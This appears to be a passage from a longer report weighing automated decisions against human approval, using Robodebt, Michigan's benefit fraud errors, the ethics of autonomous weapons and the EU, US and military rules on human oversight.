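Averaging income works for someone with a steady salary but gives the wrong answer for someone with irregular shifts. Suppose a system checks 1,000 people, of whom 800 have steady pay and 200 do not. If it is right about all of the 800 but wrong about half of the 200, it is 90% accurate overall, yet a casual worker has a 50% chance of getting a false demand.

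The people such a system misjudges may also be the least able to challenge it. The judge in the 2021 case described many benefit recipients as vulnerable and ill-equipped to challenge a debt, and referred to a "profound asymmetry" of resources and information between them and the government. Townsend, a lawyer, says in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* that many disadvantaged people will be unable to disprove a debt if they have to, which adds to their disadvantage.

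Something similar could happen with business customers. A chain's accounting software sends remittance advice that the wholesaler's program reads correctly, while the guesthouse owner pays by bank transfer and forgets the invoice number. She will get more mistaken reminders than the chain and have less time to answer them. The wholesaler can check for this by measuring its error rate for small customers separately, and could decline to automate their accounts until that rate is low enough.

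### Who answers for the mistake

When software sends a false demand for payment, each person involved can blame someone else. The collector trusted the debt file, the manager trusted the software, and the programmer followed instructions. Philosophers call the extreme version of this a responsibility gap and discuss it mostly in relation to weapons.

Robodebt did not have a true responsibility gap, because investigators could identify the people who made the important choices. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared the other four. It referred no one for prosecution because there was too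 little admissible evidence.

People were responsible for Robodebt, but it took two major inquiries and more than ten years to find out who they were. A company could make responsibility much easier to establish by recording who approved each rule and giving that person the monthly count of upheld complaints.

### Are clerks any fairer?

Human clerks can be inconsistent and biased. A clerk may release a friendly customer's order and hold an identical one from a customer who was rude on the phone, or may trust a familiar surname more than a foreign one. Software can apply the same rule to both, and the wholesaler can test it by submitting one application twice with only the owner's name changed. That test is much harder to run on a clerk, who may remember the first application. But software trained on clerks' past decisions can reproduce their prejudices.

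This is a strong argument against assuming that a human decision is fair. The 47.5% reversal rate in Michigan supports it, and neither government's record shows how many false debts unaided officers would have raised from the same files. But consistency is not enough to make decisions fair. Robodebt consistently applied its rule to hundreds of thousands of people, whereas human officers might have disagreed about the rule.

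### Appeal after the event

The right to appeal afterwards may not be an adequate substitute for human approval in advance, because many people with good grounds for an appeal never make one. In Michigan, people who appealed a fraud finding usually won. Open Minds reports that the finding survived in only 8% of appeals. But the state later reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

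In Australia, a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt when people appealed, but the government kept averaging other people's incomes. An appeal can correct one case without changing the rule that caused the error, so someone also has to look for other cases with the same error. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials keep track of important tribunal rulings and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

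It also recommended that the government generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, because a successful appeal may otherwise come too late. In October 2026, Australia resumed cancelling some welfare payments as a penalty. Welfare groups had warned that cancellations could leave people without money for food or rent, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). If someone is evicted after a cancellation, back pay two months later does not make up for it. The court expects the last payments to Robodebt claimants who ask for an individual assessment to be made by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

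A company can do better by making mistakes cheap to correct than by approving everything in advance. Suppose the wholesaler is about to send 1,000 payment reminders, 20 of them wrong. Having a clerk check them all at $5 each would cost $5,000, and if the clerk missed a fifth of the errors, four wrong reminders would still go out.

Alternatively, the wholesaler could send all 1,000 reminders with a simple way to object, and pause collection for anyone who does. Suppose 45 customers object, including 15 of the 20 with wrong reminders, and each objection costs $50 to resolve, for a total of $2,250. Another 60 customers neither pay nor reply, including the other five with wrong reminders. A clerk checks those 60 accounts before anyone stops a delivery or calls a debt collector, which costs $300 and catches four of the five errors. The total cost is $2,550, and only one customer faces a serious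 consequence by mistake.

The drawback is that 20 customers get a wrong reminder instead of four. That is acceptable if the reminder politely asks whether the records are right, but not if it accuses the customer of fraud. Senders may also misjudge how recipients will read a letter. In November 2026, Australia's treasurer confirmed a pause in "nudge" letters about employers' pension contributions after reports compared them to Robodebt (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*).

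### The clerk whose job goes

If software replaces the clerk who checks the wholesaler's payments, the clerk loses an income through no fault of their own, while the wholesaler keeps most of the savings.

This is not a good reason to keep review that catches nothing. The wholesaler doesn't owe anyone a permanent job approving matches that need no approval, and few people would find such a job satisfying. But the clerk has a reasonable claim to some of the savings, especially if the software learned to match payments from years of the clerk's work. The wholesaler could offer notice, severance pay, retraining, or first choice of the new jobs handling disputes.

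Customers can lose out too, because clerks notice problems that managers do not. According to the royal commission, a long-serving worker told a journalist in January 2017 that colleagues had warned the data matching would produce incorrect debts. The worker also said that officers could not check the software's results against evidence people had already provided. The minister's reply did not address the incorrect debts. Keeping experienced staff therefore protects customers only if managers let them check the software and listen to what they find.

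### What better accuracy would answer

Better accuracy would resolve much of the complaint about harm. If Robodebt had been right about 99.9% of its 433,000 people, it would have sent false demands to 433 of them. Better accuracy would also resolve much of the complaint that errors fall on the weakest, if it were equally high for people with irregular pay. But a more accurate estimate would not have given the government a legal right to collect debts based on averages, and better matching software makes the clerk's job less secure.

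The 433 could also find it harder to get anyone to believe them. If they all objected, along with 5% of the people who do owe money, only about one objection in 50 would be valid. Staff who had rejected the previous 49 might not read the next one carefully. High accuracy is some reason to believe a demand, but the person handling an objection can't use it to determine whether this customer is one of the exceptions. The wholesaler should therefore keep someone with the time and authority to investigate disputes, even after people no longer approve matches.

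## Moral objections to autonomous killing and the argument from accuracy

The argument from accuracy is that if machines would kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do in the same battles, an army that keeps sending soldiers is accepting extra deaths. Anyone who wants a person to approve each strike has to show that the machines would not kill fewer innocent people, or that something else matters enough to justify the extra deaths.

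### Arkin's case against the human soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known version of the argument. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". Soldiers take revenge for dead friends, misunderstand unclear orders and feel pressure to produce a high body count. Arkin thinks it is unreasonable to expect all of them to follow the laws of war in conditions that no human was designed for.

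He gives six reasons why robots might do better. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It could carry better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls. It would feel no anger or fear. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may be one reason an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could combine more information in less time. And a robot that worked beside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter them.

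These are hopes about design, and Arkin's laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. The point about self-protection is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on sophisticated software, but it applies equally to a remotely piloted drone, whose pilot is also in no danger. The point about scenario fulfilment is weaker, since the Patriot software of 2003 also misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles.

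Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite him. He thinks robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations, alongside people. If robots did follow those laws better, there might be a moral duty to use them. Until then, he supported the moratorium that the United Nations expert Christof Heyns had called for in 2013.

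*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, goes further. It argues that a state must deploy autonomous weapons once they match the average performance of systems with a human in the loop, because fewer people would then suffer the psychological harm and guilt of killing. That is a real benefit, but average performance is a low standard. If the best drone crews make half as many mistakes as the average crew, a state could train the others to match them. Soldiers may also still suffer psychological harm. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on soldiers who fight in teams with machines, suggests that this could expose them to new kinds of moral injury.

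### Four premises

The argument from accuracy depends on four claims:

1. The machine would wrongly kill fewer people per attack than the soldiers it replaces.
2. The army would not make so many more attacks that the total rose anyway.
3. No other arrangement, such as soldiers aided by the same software, would kill fewer people still.
4. Nothing else about the killing matters enough to outweigh the lives saved.

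Nobody can yet confirm the first claim for most kinds of attack, because armies do not publish how often their human teams hit the wrong people. This lack of data should trouble both sides. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, points out that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare the weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally.

The second claim can be false even when the first is true. Suppose soldiers make 100 attacks and wrongly kill 10 people. Drones wrongly kill 5 people per 100 attacks, but they put no one on the attacking side in danger, so the army makes 300 attacks. The error rate halves, but the number of people wrongly killed rises from 10 to 15.

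The third claim matters most for human approval. The threshold formula implies that an army that cares only about avoiding wrongful strikes will always keep a person who can veto strikes but not order them. The argument from accuracy can justify replacing a soldier who picks targets, but justifying removal of the veto as well takes a further premise about what the army loses by keeping it. Sometimes there is such a premise, as when a missile is seconds from a ship, but sometimes keeping the veto only means that a few more fighters get away.

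### How much risk an army may impose

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) defends autonomous weapons without relying only on a count of lives saved and lost. It starts with the example of a bridge, which engineers must make reliable enough for certain loads and weather. Simpson and Müller call this standard the bridge's *tolerance level*. If the bridge collapses, the driver is to blame if he took a 7-ton truck over a 5-ton limit, and the builder is to blame if he used too much sand in the concrete. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

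A weapon's tolerance level would be how often it may attack the wrong people. Simpson and Müller give the example of one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. That non-combatant's death would still be a tragedy, but nobody would be blameworthy for it.

Civilians may object to any such rate because they never agreed to the risk, and the people it protects are the enemy's soldiers. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously and answer it by comparing safety policies for 20 million people. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

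| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| One-sided cut | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Deeper equal cut | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

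The shifted risk saves nine more lives than the equal cut, but it exposes a million people to five times the risk they would face if the government did nothing. Lenman thinks this is wrong, because anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. The one-sided cut is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller say a good autonomous weapon would resemble the one-sided cut, because the attacking soldiers would face no danger and the enemy's civilians would face less than they would from human troops. The deeper equal cut would be fairer, but they think the technology cannot achieve it.

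Simpson and Müller conclude that an autonomous weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. In their view, an army may not protect its own soldiers by making the enemy's civilians less safe. They expect some weapons to meet these conditions, most easily in air-to-air combat, under water, in space and in nearly uninhabited areas.

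These conditions can rule out using software in some places even when it would reduce total deaths. Suppose 900,000 townspeople and 100,000 farmers each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongful death from human troops. Software halves the risk in the towns, but it often mistakes farm tools for weapons and doubles the risk on the farms. Expected wrongful deaths fall from 1,000 to 650, but those among farmers rise from 100 to 200. Risk has again been shifted, this time onto the farmers. An army that followed Lenman's principle would have to keep the software away from the farms, even though it would cause fewer wrongful deaths overall than the soldiers.

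Simpson and Müller require that risk be kept as low as feasible. If a human veto would prevent some wrongful strikes with few drawbacks, a weapon without one does not meet that standard, though they do not dwell on this consequence. They sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban", and one regulation could require a person to approve each attack.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should put on trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers could not predict what a machine that learns from experience would do, and they may have warned the buyer about that. The commander did not control the machine's choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and if it could suffer in a way that mattered morally, sending it to war would be no better than sending a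 soldier.

Sparrow concludes that nobody could fairly be held responsible. He thinks this responsibility gap makes such weapons wrong to use, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. If nobody can, he says, we treat our enemies "like vermin". Their families are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. It concerns future machines with something like desires and values of their own. He compares the autonomous weapons of his day to artillery. A shell may land in the wrong place, and the officer who orders the firing accepts that risk. A drone that hits a bus it has misclassified as a missile launcher is much closer to the stray shell than to those future machines, so the people who launched it can be held responsible.

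Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, think someone could be held responsible even for the future machine. A senior officer or politician could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machines do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Sparrow worried that blaming the commander would be unfair, but consent removes much of the unfairness. The agreement would also give someone powerful a strong reason to keep bad weapons out of use, and if no general were willing to sign, that may be a sign that the weapons should not be used.

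But Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, except that the person blamed has consented. A general who signed the agreement two years ago may know nothing about the killing, so the victim's family could have someone to punish without getting an explanation.

Simpson and Müller deny that the responsibility gap exists. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can choose whom to kill but cannot be fully responsible for it. Simpson and Müller reply that when the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, sends abducted children to kill, its leader Joseph Kony and the adults who helped him are responsible. In the same way, they argue, whoever gives a weapon to a machine that is not competent to use it is responsible for what happens.

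That works well for reckless commanders, but less well for a careful one whose thoroughly tested weapon makes a rare mistake. For such cases, Simpson and Müller separate blame from liability. A drug company may be right to sell a malaria pill that causes hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, and may still owe that patient compensation. A state could likewise pay the families of people its weapons wrongly killed, without proof that an officer was at fault. Having to pay would give the state a reason to buy better weapons. Families would still not have the account of reasons that Sparrow thinks they are owed, though an honest investigation might supply part of it.

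Some newer work goes further in treating the weapon as equipment. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the Pentagon to define the human judgement required throughout the engagement instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on. If someone had to decide and record where, when and against what the weapon could be used, investigators could start with the people named in that record.

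A more accurate weapon kills fewer people by mistake, but it also makes each of those deaths harder to blame on anyone. A commander is reckless to rely on a weapon that errs once in ten attacks, but probably not to rely on one that errs once in 100,000. State liability therefore becomes more important as weapons improve. It also becomes cheaper because there are fewer deaths to pay for, so a state that is confident in its weapons has little excuse for refusing to accept liability.

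Keeping a person in the loop does not remove the problem either. Sparrow describes a pilot who fires at an aircraft because software has wrongly labelled it as hostile. The pilot pressed the button, but the mistake was in the software's classification. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the spread of modern AI into many more military tasks is now a more urgent issue than autonomy. If that is right, cases where a person approves a target on software's advice deserve at least as much attention as weapons that need no approval.

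### Whether a machine can respect the people it kills

Christof Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro object to the way an autonomous weapon kills, whoever the victim is. As Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka summarise the objection in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a machine does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one, and it treats a person as a data point. A human soldier might think again and decide not to shoot, but nobody can appeal to the humanity of a program. On this view, even the lawful killing of an enemy fighter by such a weapon would violate the fighter's dignity.

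Critics reply that there has never been much dignity in war. An artillery crew 20 kilometres away doesn't know whom its shells will kill. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot the driver of a car after half a second's thought. It may also make no difference to the victim whether a person or a machine fired. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, calls the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

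This reply shows that autonomous weapons are not the only disrespectful ones, without showing that they are respectful. Someone could accept the comparison with artillery and conclude that artillery is disrespectful too. But most people who raise the objection do not want to ban artillery, so they need to explain why autonomous weapons are different.

One possible explanation is that the machine sorts people. An artillery crew aims at a place, but a weapon that searches a town for fighters compares each person with a profile, and someone has to decide beforehand which features are enough to justify killing. That seems worse to many people than firing a shell at a trench. But an analyst who takes 20 seconds over each name can use the same profile, so the objection is to a method of targeting rather than to machines in particular.

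The objection based on mercy is harder to dismiss. A sniper who sees a lawful target carrying a child's bicycle home might let him go, despite having no duty to do so. A test of targeting software would count the same decision as a false negative, so an army that improved its software by that measure would be training it to attack people a sniper might spare. Programmers could add rules for sparing people, but if a rule spared anyone with a bicycle, fighters would soon start using bicycles for protection.

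Soldiers can also be cruel to people whom the law protects, and Arkin would willingly give up occasional mercy to end revenge killings. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns about that trade-off. It points out that colonial warfare and genocide involved systematic violence, and questions whether killing without emotion is more restrained. A machine would not massacre a village out of rage, but it would also not refuse an order to do so unless someone had built it to refuse.

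Simpson and Müller expect the sense of indignity to fade. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines until they got used to them, and soldiers no longer think of artillery as unchivalrous. What counts as an insult depends partly on convention, so being killed by a robot may stop seeming like one. They are probably right that the feeling will fade. But people have also got used to things they should have kept objecting to, such as public executions, so getting used to killing by robots would not show that the objection was mistaken.

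In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow partly accepts the argument from accuracy. He grants that the usual criticisms might not rule out using autonomous weapons in certain restricted roles against particular sorts of targets, though he thinks their use against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He rests his remaining case on respect, which is sensible because better target recognition cannot refute that objection.

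### Killing for the right reasons

Suppose two soldiers each shoot an enemy fighter who is about to attack a village. One shoots to protect the villagers. The other hates the fighter's ethnic group and has been hoping to kill one of its members. Both shots are lawful and save the village, yet many people would say the second soldier did something wrong.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise a related objection, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons because it does not act to protect anyone. They also argue that moral reasoning cannot be written down as a set of rules, so nobody could program it into a weapon. Robillard (2018) rejects both their view and Sparrow's in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons.

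The simplest reply is that victims are owed good outcomes, whatever the attacker's motives. A villager choosing between a kind soldier who often hits bystanders and a hateful one who never does should choose the hateful one. The villager has good reason to worry about what the hateful soldier might do next week, but a machine's test record could settle the same worry about the machine better than an inspection of its motives.

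A guided missile has no reasons either, but no one objects to it on that ground, because the person who fired it had reasons. The same is only partly true of an autonomous weapon. A commander can have a good reason to attack the tanks in a valley without having any reason to attack the particular vehicle the weapon chose. The general reason covers that vehicle if it is a tank, but if it is an ambulance, no one had a reason to destroy it.

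The objection also has a practical side. A soldier who understands why we spare the wounded can recognise a wounded man in a situation no instructor described, while software that has only learned what wounded people usually look like may fail to. Modern AI learns from examples instead of following a programmer's list of moral rules, so the claim that morality cannot be written as rules has lost some of its force. Tests can partly show whether such a system handles unfamiliar cases well.

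The tests cannot settle whether a killing without good reasons is wrong in itself. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that it is, but they present this as a *pro tanto* objection, which counts against the weapon and can be outweighed. So even if they are right, saving enough lives could justify using the weapon.

### Whether safer weapons make wars easier to start

Leaders suffer politically when their soldiers are killed. Many critics fear that weapons which spare soldiers will make leaders too willing to fight. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a book on public attitudes to combat drones, notes that such arguments had largely rested on anecdote.

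The usual reply is that the same is true of other weapons. Armour, cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones protect the side that has them, and few people think an army should leave its soldiers exposed to discourage politicians from going to war. A weapon that makes war easier also makes it easier to stop a massacre in another country.

The reply shows that the objection is not mainly about autonomy, but it doesn't refute the objection, because a bad effect is still bad when it has several causes. Autonomy could also enlarge the effect, because a leader who wants to send 10,000 piloted drones needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, call the worry serious and don't resolve it. They add that concentrating so much power in a few hands would undermine the hope that soldiers will refuse to fight in unjust wars.

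Greater accuracy may lead to more civilian deaths if it makes leaders more willing to start wars. Suppose a war fought by soldiers would wrongly kill 1,000 civilians, and one fought by autonomous weapons would kill 600. If having the autonomous weapons doubles the chance that a leader starts the war, from 30% to 60%, expected civilian deaths rise from 300 to 360. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

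The example also shows that Simpson and Müller's defence assumes the war would happen with or without autonomous weapons. They compare such a weapon to a dam above a valley. The dam might burst, but it still makes the villagers safer if it is less dangerous than the floods it prevents. The comparison works because the floods would have come anyway. If the war would not have happened without the weapons, the civilians would otherwise have been at peace, and almost any weapon puts them at more risk than peace would.

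### An officer's mistaken order

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

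In a piece published in October 2026 by the Modern War Institute at West Point, he concludes that a machine should not make such decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But a child crouching by a city street could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling these apart takes a kind of judgement that more data and computing power will not provide.

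Arkin could use the same story to argue the other side. Ramos had air support, elite troops, radio contact and decades of military doctrine to draw on, and he gave the wrong order. He was exhausted and under fire, and each new report fitted what he already believed. This is almost exactly what Arkin describes as scenario fulfilment, and a robot could have waited because it would have had no life to protect.

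It is far from clear that a machine would have done better, though. Ramos's inputs all pointed to the same conclusion, so software with the same inputs might have fired sooner and with more confidence. He needed information that those inputs didn't provide, such as the exact position of his own men. Ramos says AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still have decided whether to give the order, and this use of AI fits the third premise of the argument from accuracy better than either extreme does.

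His story supports Sparrow more strongly. Within moments of the mistake, a person who knew what had happened and why said that it was his fault, which no machine could have done. But Ramos could take responsibility for his men's fire without having pulled a trigger or seen the target himself, so an officer might do the same for a machine's fire.

A single case cannot show how often officers or machines get such decisions wrong, or what Ramos means by judgement. He may mean reading people's intentions correctly, in which case trials could one day prove him wrong. But if he means understanding what it is to kill someone, his objection is the one about reasons or dignity, and no trial would count against it.

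### What people choose when the machine errs less

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often point to public opposition. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how firm that opposition is. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander has found a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with either a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot chooses the target, or an autonomous drone, whose program selects the target. Each participant read one of five versions of the story and said which drone they preferred.

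| What the story said about mistaking civilians for insurgents | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to do it | About 13% |
| Remote-controlled drone somewhat more likely | About 61% |
| Remote-controlled drone much more likely | About 66% |

(The last three shares follow from the 7% and the odds ratios that Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report.)

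A modest advantage in accuracy raised support for the autonomous drone from a small minority to a majority. A larger advantage added little, and the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. About a third of the participants still chose the human pilot in the story where the pilot's drone was much more likely to hit civilians, either because they did not believe the figures or because they cared about something other than accuracy.

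Many participants seem to have assumed that machines make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 people estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. But people who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so beliefs about error don't explain all the aversion.

The fifth version tested the responsibility gap by setting the risks equal and adding that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those people were no less willing to use one.

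To test the role of dignity, the researchers questioned 836 of the original participants again a month later. They asked whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity. People who scored high on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link was not significant among those who had read that the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41% thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing. Philosophers who speak of dignity may be describing something that other people feel but would not call dignity.

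The experiment has an important bias, because none of the five versions said that the autonomous drone made more mistakes. Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) had made the same complaint about an earlier experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, which used only scenarios favourable to autonomous weapons. It argued that researchers learn more about what the public thinks from neutral questions. The complaint is fair if the aim is to measure current opinion, but the hypothetical figures are useful for finding out whether accuracy would change people's minds.

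Newer studies suggest that evidence of greater accuracy would change many people's minds about autonomous weapons, in several countries. *Mind over Metal*, a follow-up by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann, covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Overall support was higher in China. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that moral conviction is common in American attitudes to these weapons, but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

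A majority can be wrong about a moral question. The survey respondents were also in no danger from either drone. The villagers might answer differently, and Lenman's principle requires that the risk be justified to them.

### What a more accurate weapon would still leave open

Some objections depend on the limits of today's technology. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the pace of change is a major problem for any ban based on the current state of technology. The table sorts the objections by how they would be affected if autonomous weapons became much more accurate than soldiers.

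| Objection | Effect of better accuracy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon kills civilians or people who are surrendering | Answers it, if the tests match real use | A few deaths |
| Its mistakes fall on particular groups | Answers it only if each group is safer | Any group for which the software does worse |
| Nobody can answer for a wrongful death | Weakens it, because such deaths are rarer | Each of those deaths, with less chance that anyone is to blame |
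| The weapon cannot act for the right reasons | Weakens it, by showing that the weapon handles unfamiliar cases | The claim that killing without reasons is wrong in itself |
| Being killed by a machine violates dignity | Leaves it untouched | All of it, including for lawful targets |
| Wars become easier to start | Leaves it untouched or strengthens it | All of it |

A moral objection to autonomous killing can hold however accurate the machines are and still be outweighed. Someone who thinks that autonomous killing violates dignity still has to say how many innocent lives they would give up to prevent it. If soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people and machines 99, it seems reasonable to keep the soldiers. If the machines would wrongly kill only 10, the other 90 people and their families could fairly ask why the manner of an enemy fighter's death mattered more than their lives. Someone who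 believes the prohibition is absolute would keep the soldiers in both cases, but the experiments suggest that most people's answers would depend on the numbers.

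## Laws, military policy and contracts that require a human decision

None of the main laws, policies and contracts that keep people involved in automated decisions sets an accuracy level at which human involvement is no longer required. They use words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", and regulators, courts or generals decide what those words require.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What a person must do | Standard for accuracy |
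|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation | Organisations that make decisions about individuals | Make the decision, or in many cases review it on request | None |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of AI that scores people's credit | Oversee the system and be able to override it | "Appropriate"; the maker declares the figure |
| US internal-control law | Companies listed in the United States | Authorise transactions, one by one or through a general rule | "Reasonable" assurance |
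| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | "Acceptable levels" of unintended engagements |
| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies | Stay accountable for how the agency uses AI | Performs "as required" |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Pentagon users of its AI model Claude | Keep Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare | None |

### Decisions about individuals in the EU

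Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Matching a payment to an invoice rarely has such an effect, but refusing credit often does. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically.

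An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 therefore often allows software to decide first, with human review only if the person objects. Michigan's experience with benefit claimants suggests that many people with good grounds to object never do.

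In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule by having a clerk give the final approval. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

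The ruling is consistent with what experiments have found about human reviewers. If a clerk refuses every applicant below a certain score, the score determines the outcome, even though a person enters the decision. The court did not define how much reliance on a score is too much. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A company could test for this by counting how often its clerks depart from the score and how often they are right to do so.

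In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

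Article 22 protects individuals, not companies. If the furniture wholesaler sells in Germany, a hotel chain there cannot use Article 22 to challenge a refusal of credit. The owner of the six-room guesthouse can if she trades under her own name. If she has set up a company, she probably can't, unless the software assessed her personal finances because she guarantees the company's debts.

In the United States, the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act let a business that is refused trade credit demand written reasons from the supplier, if it asks within 60 days. The business has no right to have a person make the decision.

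### Changes to the European rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the situations in which software may decide alone. An automated decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help a lender with clerks who could check applications, which at present has trouble arguing that automation is necessary. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The change still appears to be a proposal, and it needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

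A new EU consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, will let consumers ask for a human review when a lender has used automated processing to assess whether they can repay.

The EU AI Act classifies AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Makers must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Lenders must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

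The Act does not require a person to approve each score, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But it sets no test of how many errors they catch, so a lender could formally comply even if its overseers catch very few. The maker has to state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions, which lets the lender compare products. The Act does not cover AI for military purposes.

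### Internal control in listed companies

American companies listed on a stock exchange must have controls over their accounting, but the law does not require a person to approve each entry. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires controls that give "reasonable assurances" that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". It defines "reasonable" as the level of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added a requirement that management assess its controls over financial reporting every year and, at larger companies, that the outside auditor check them too.

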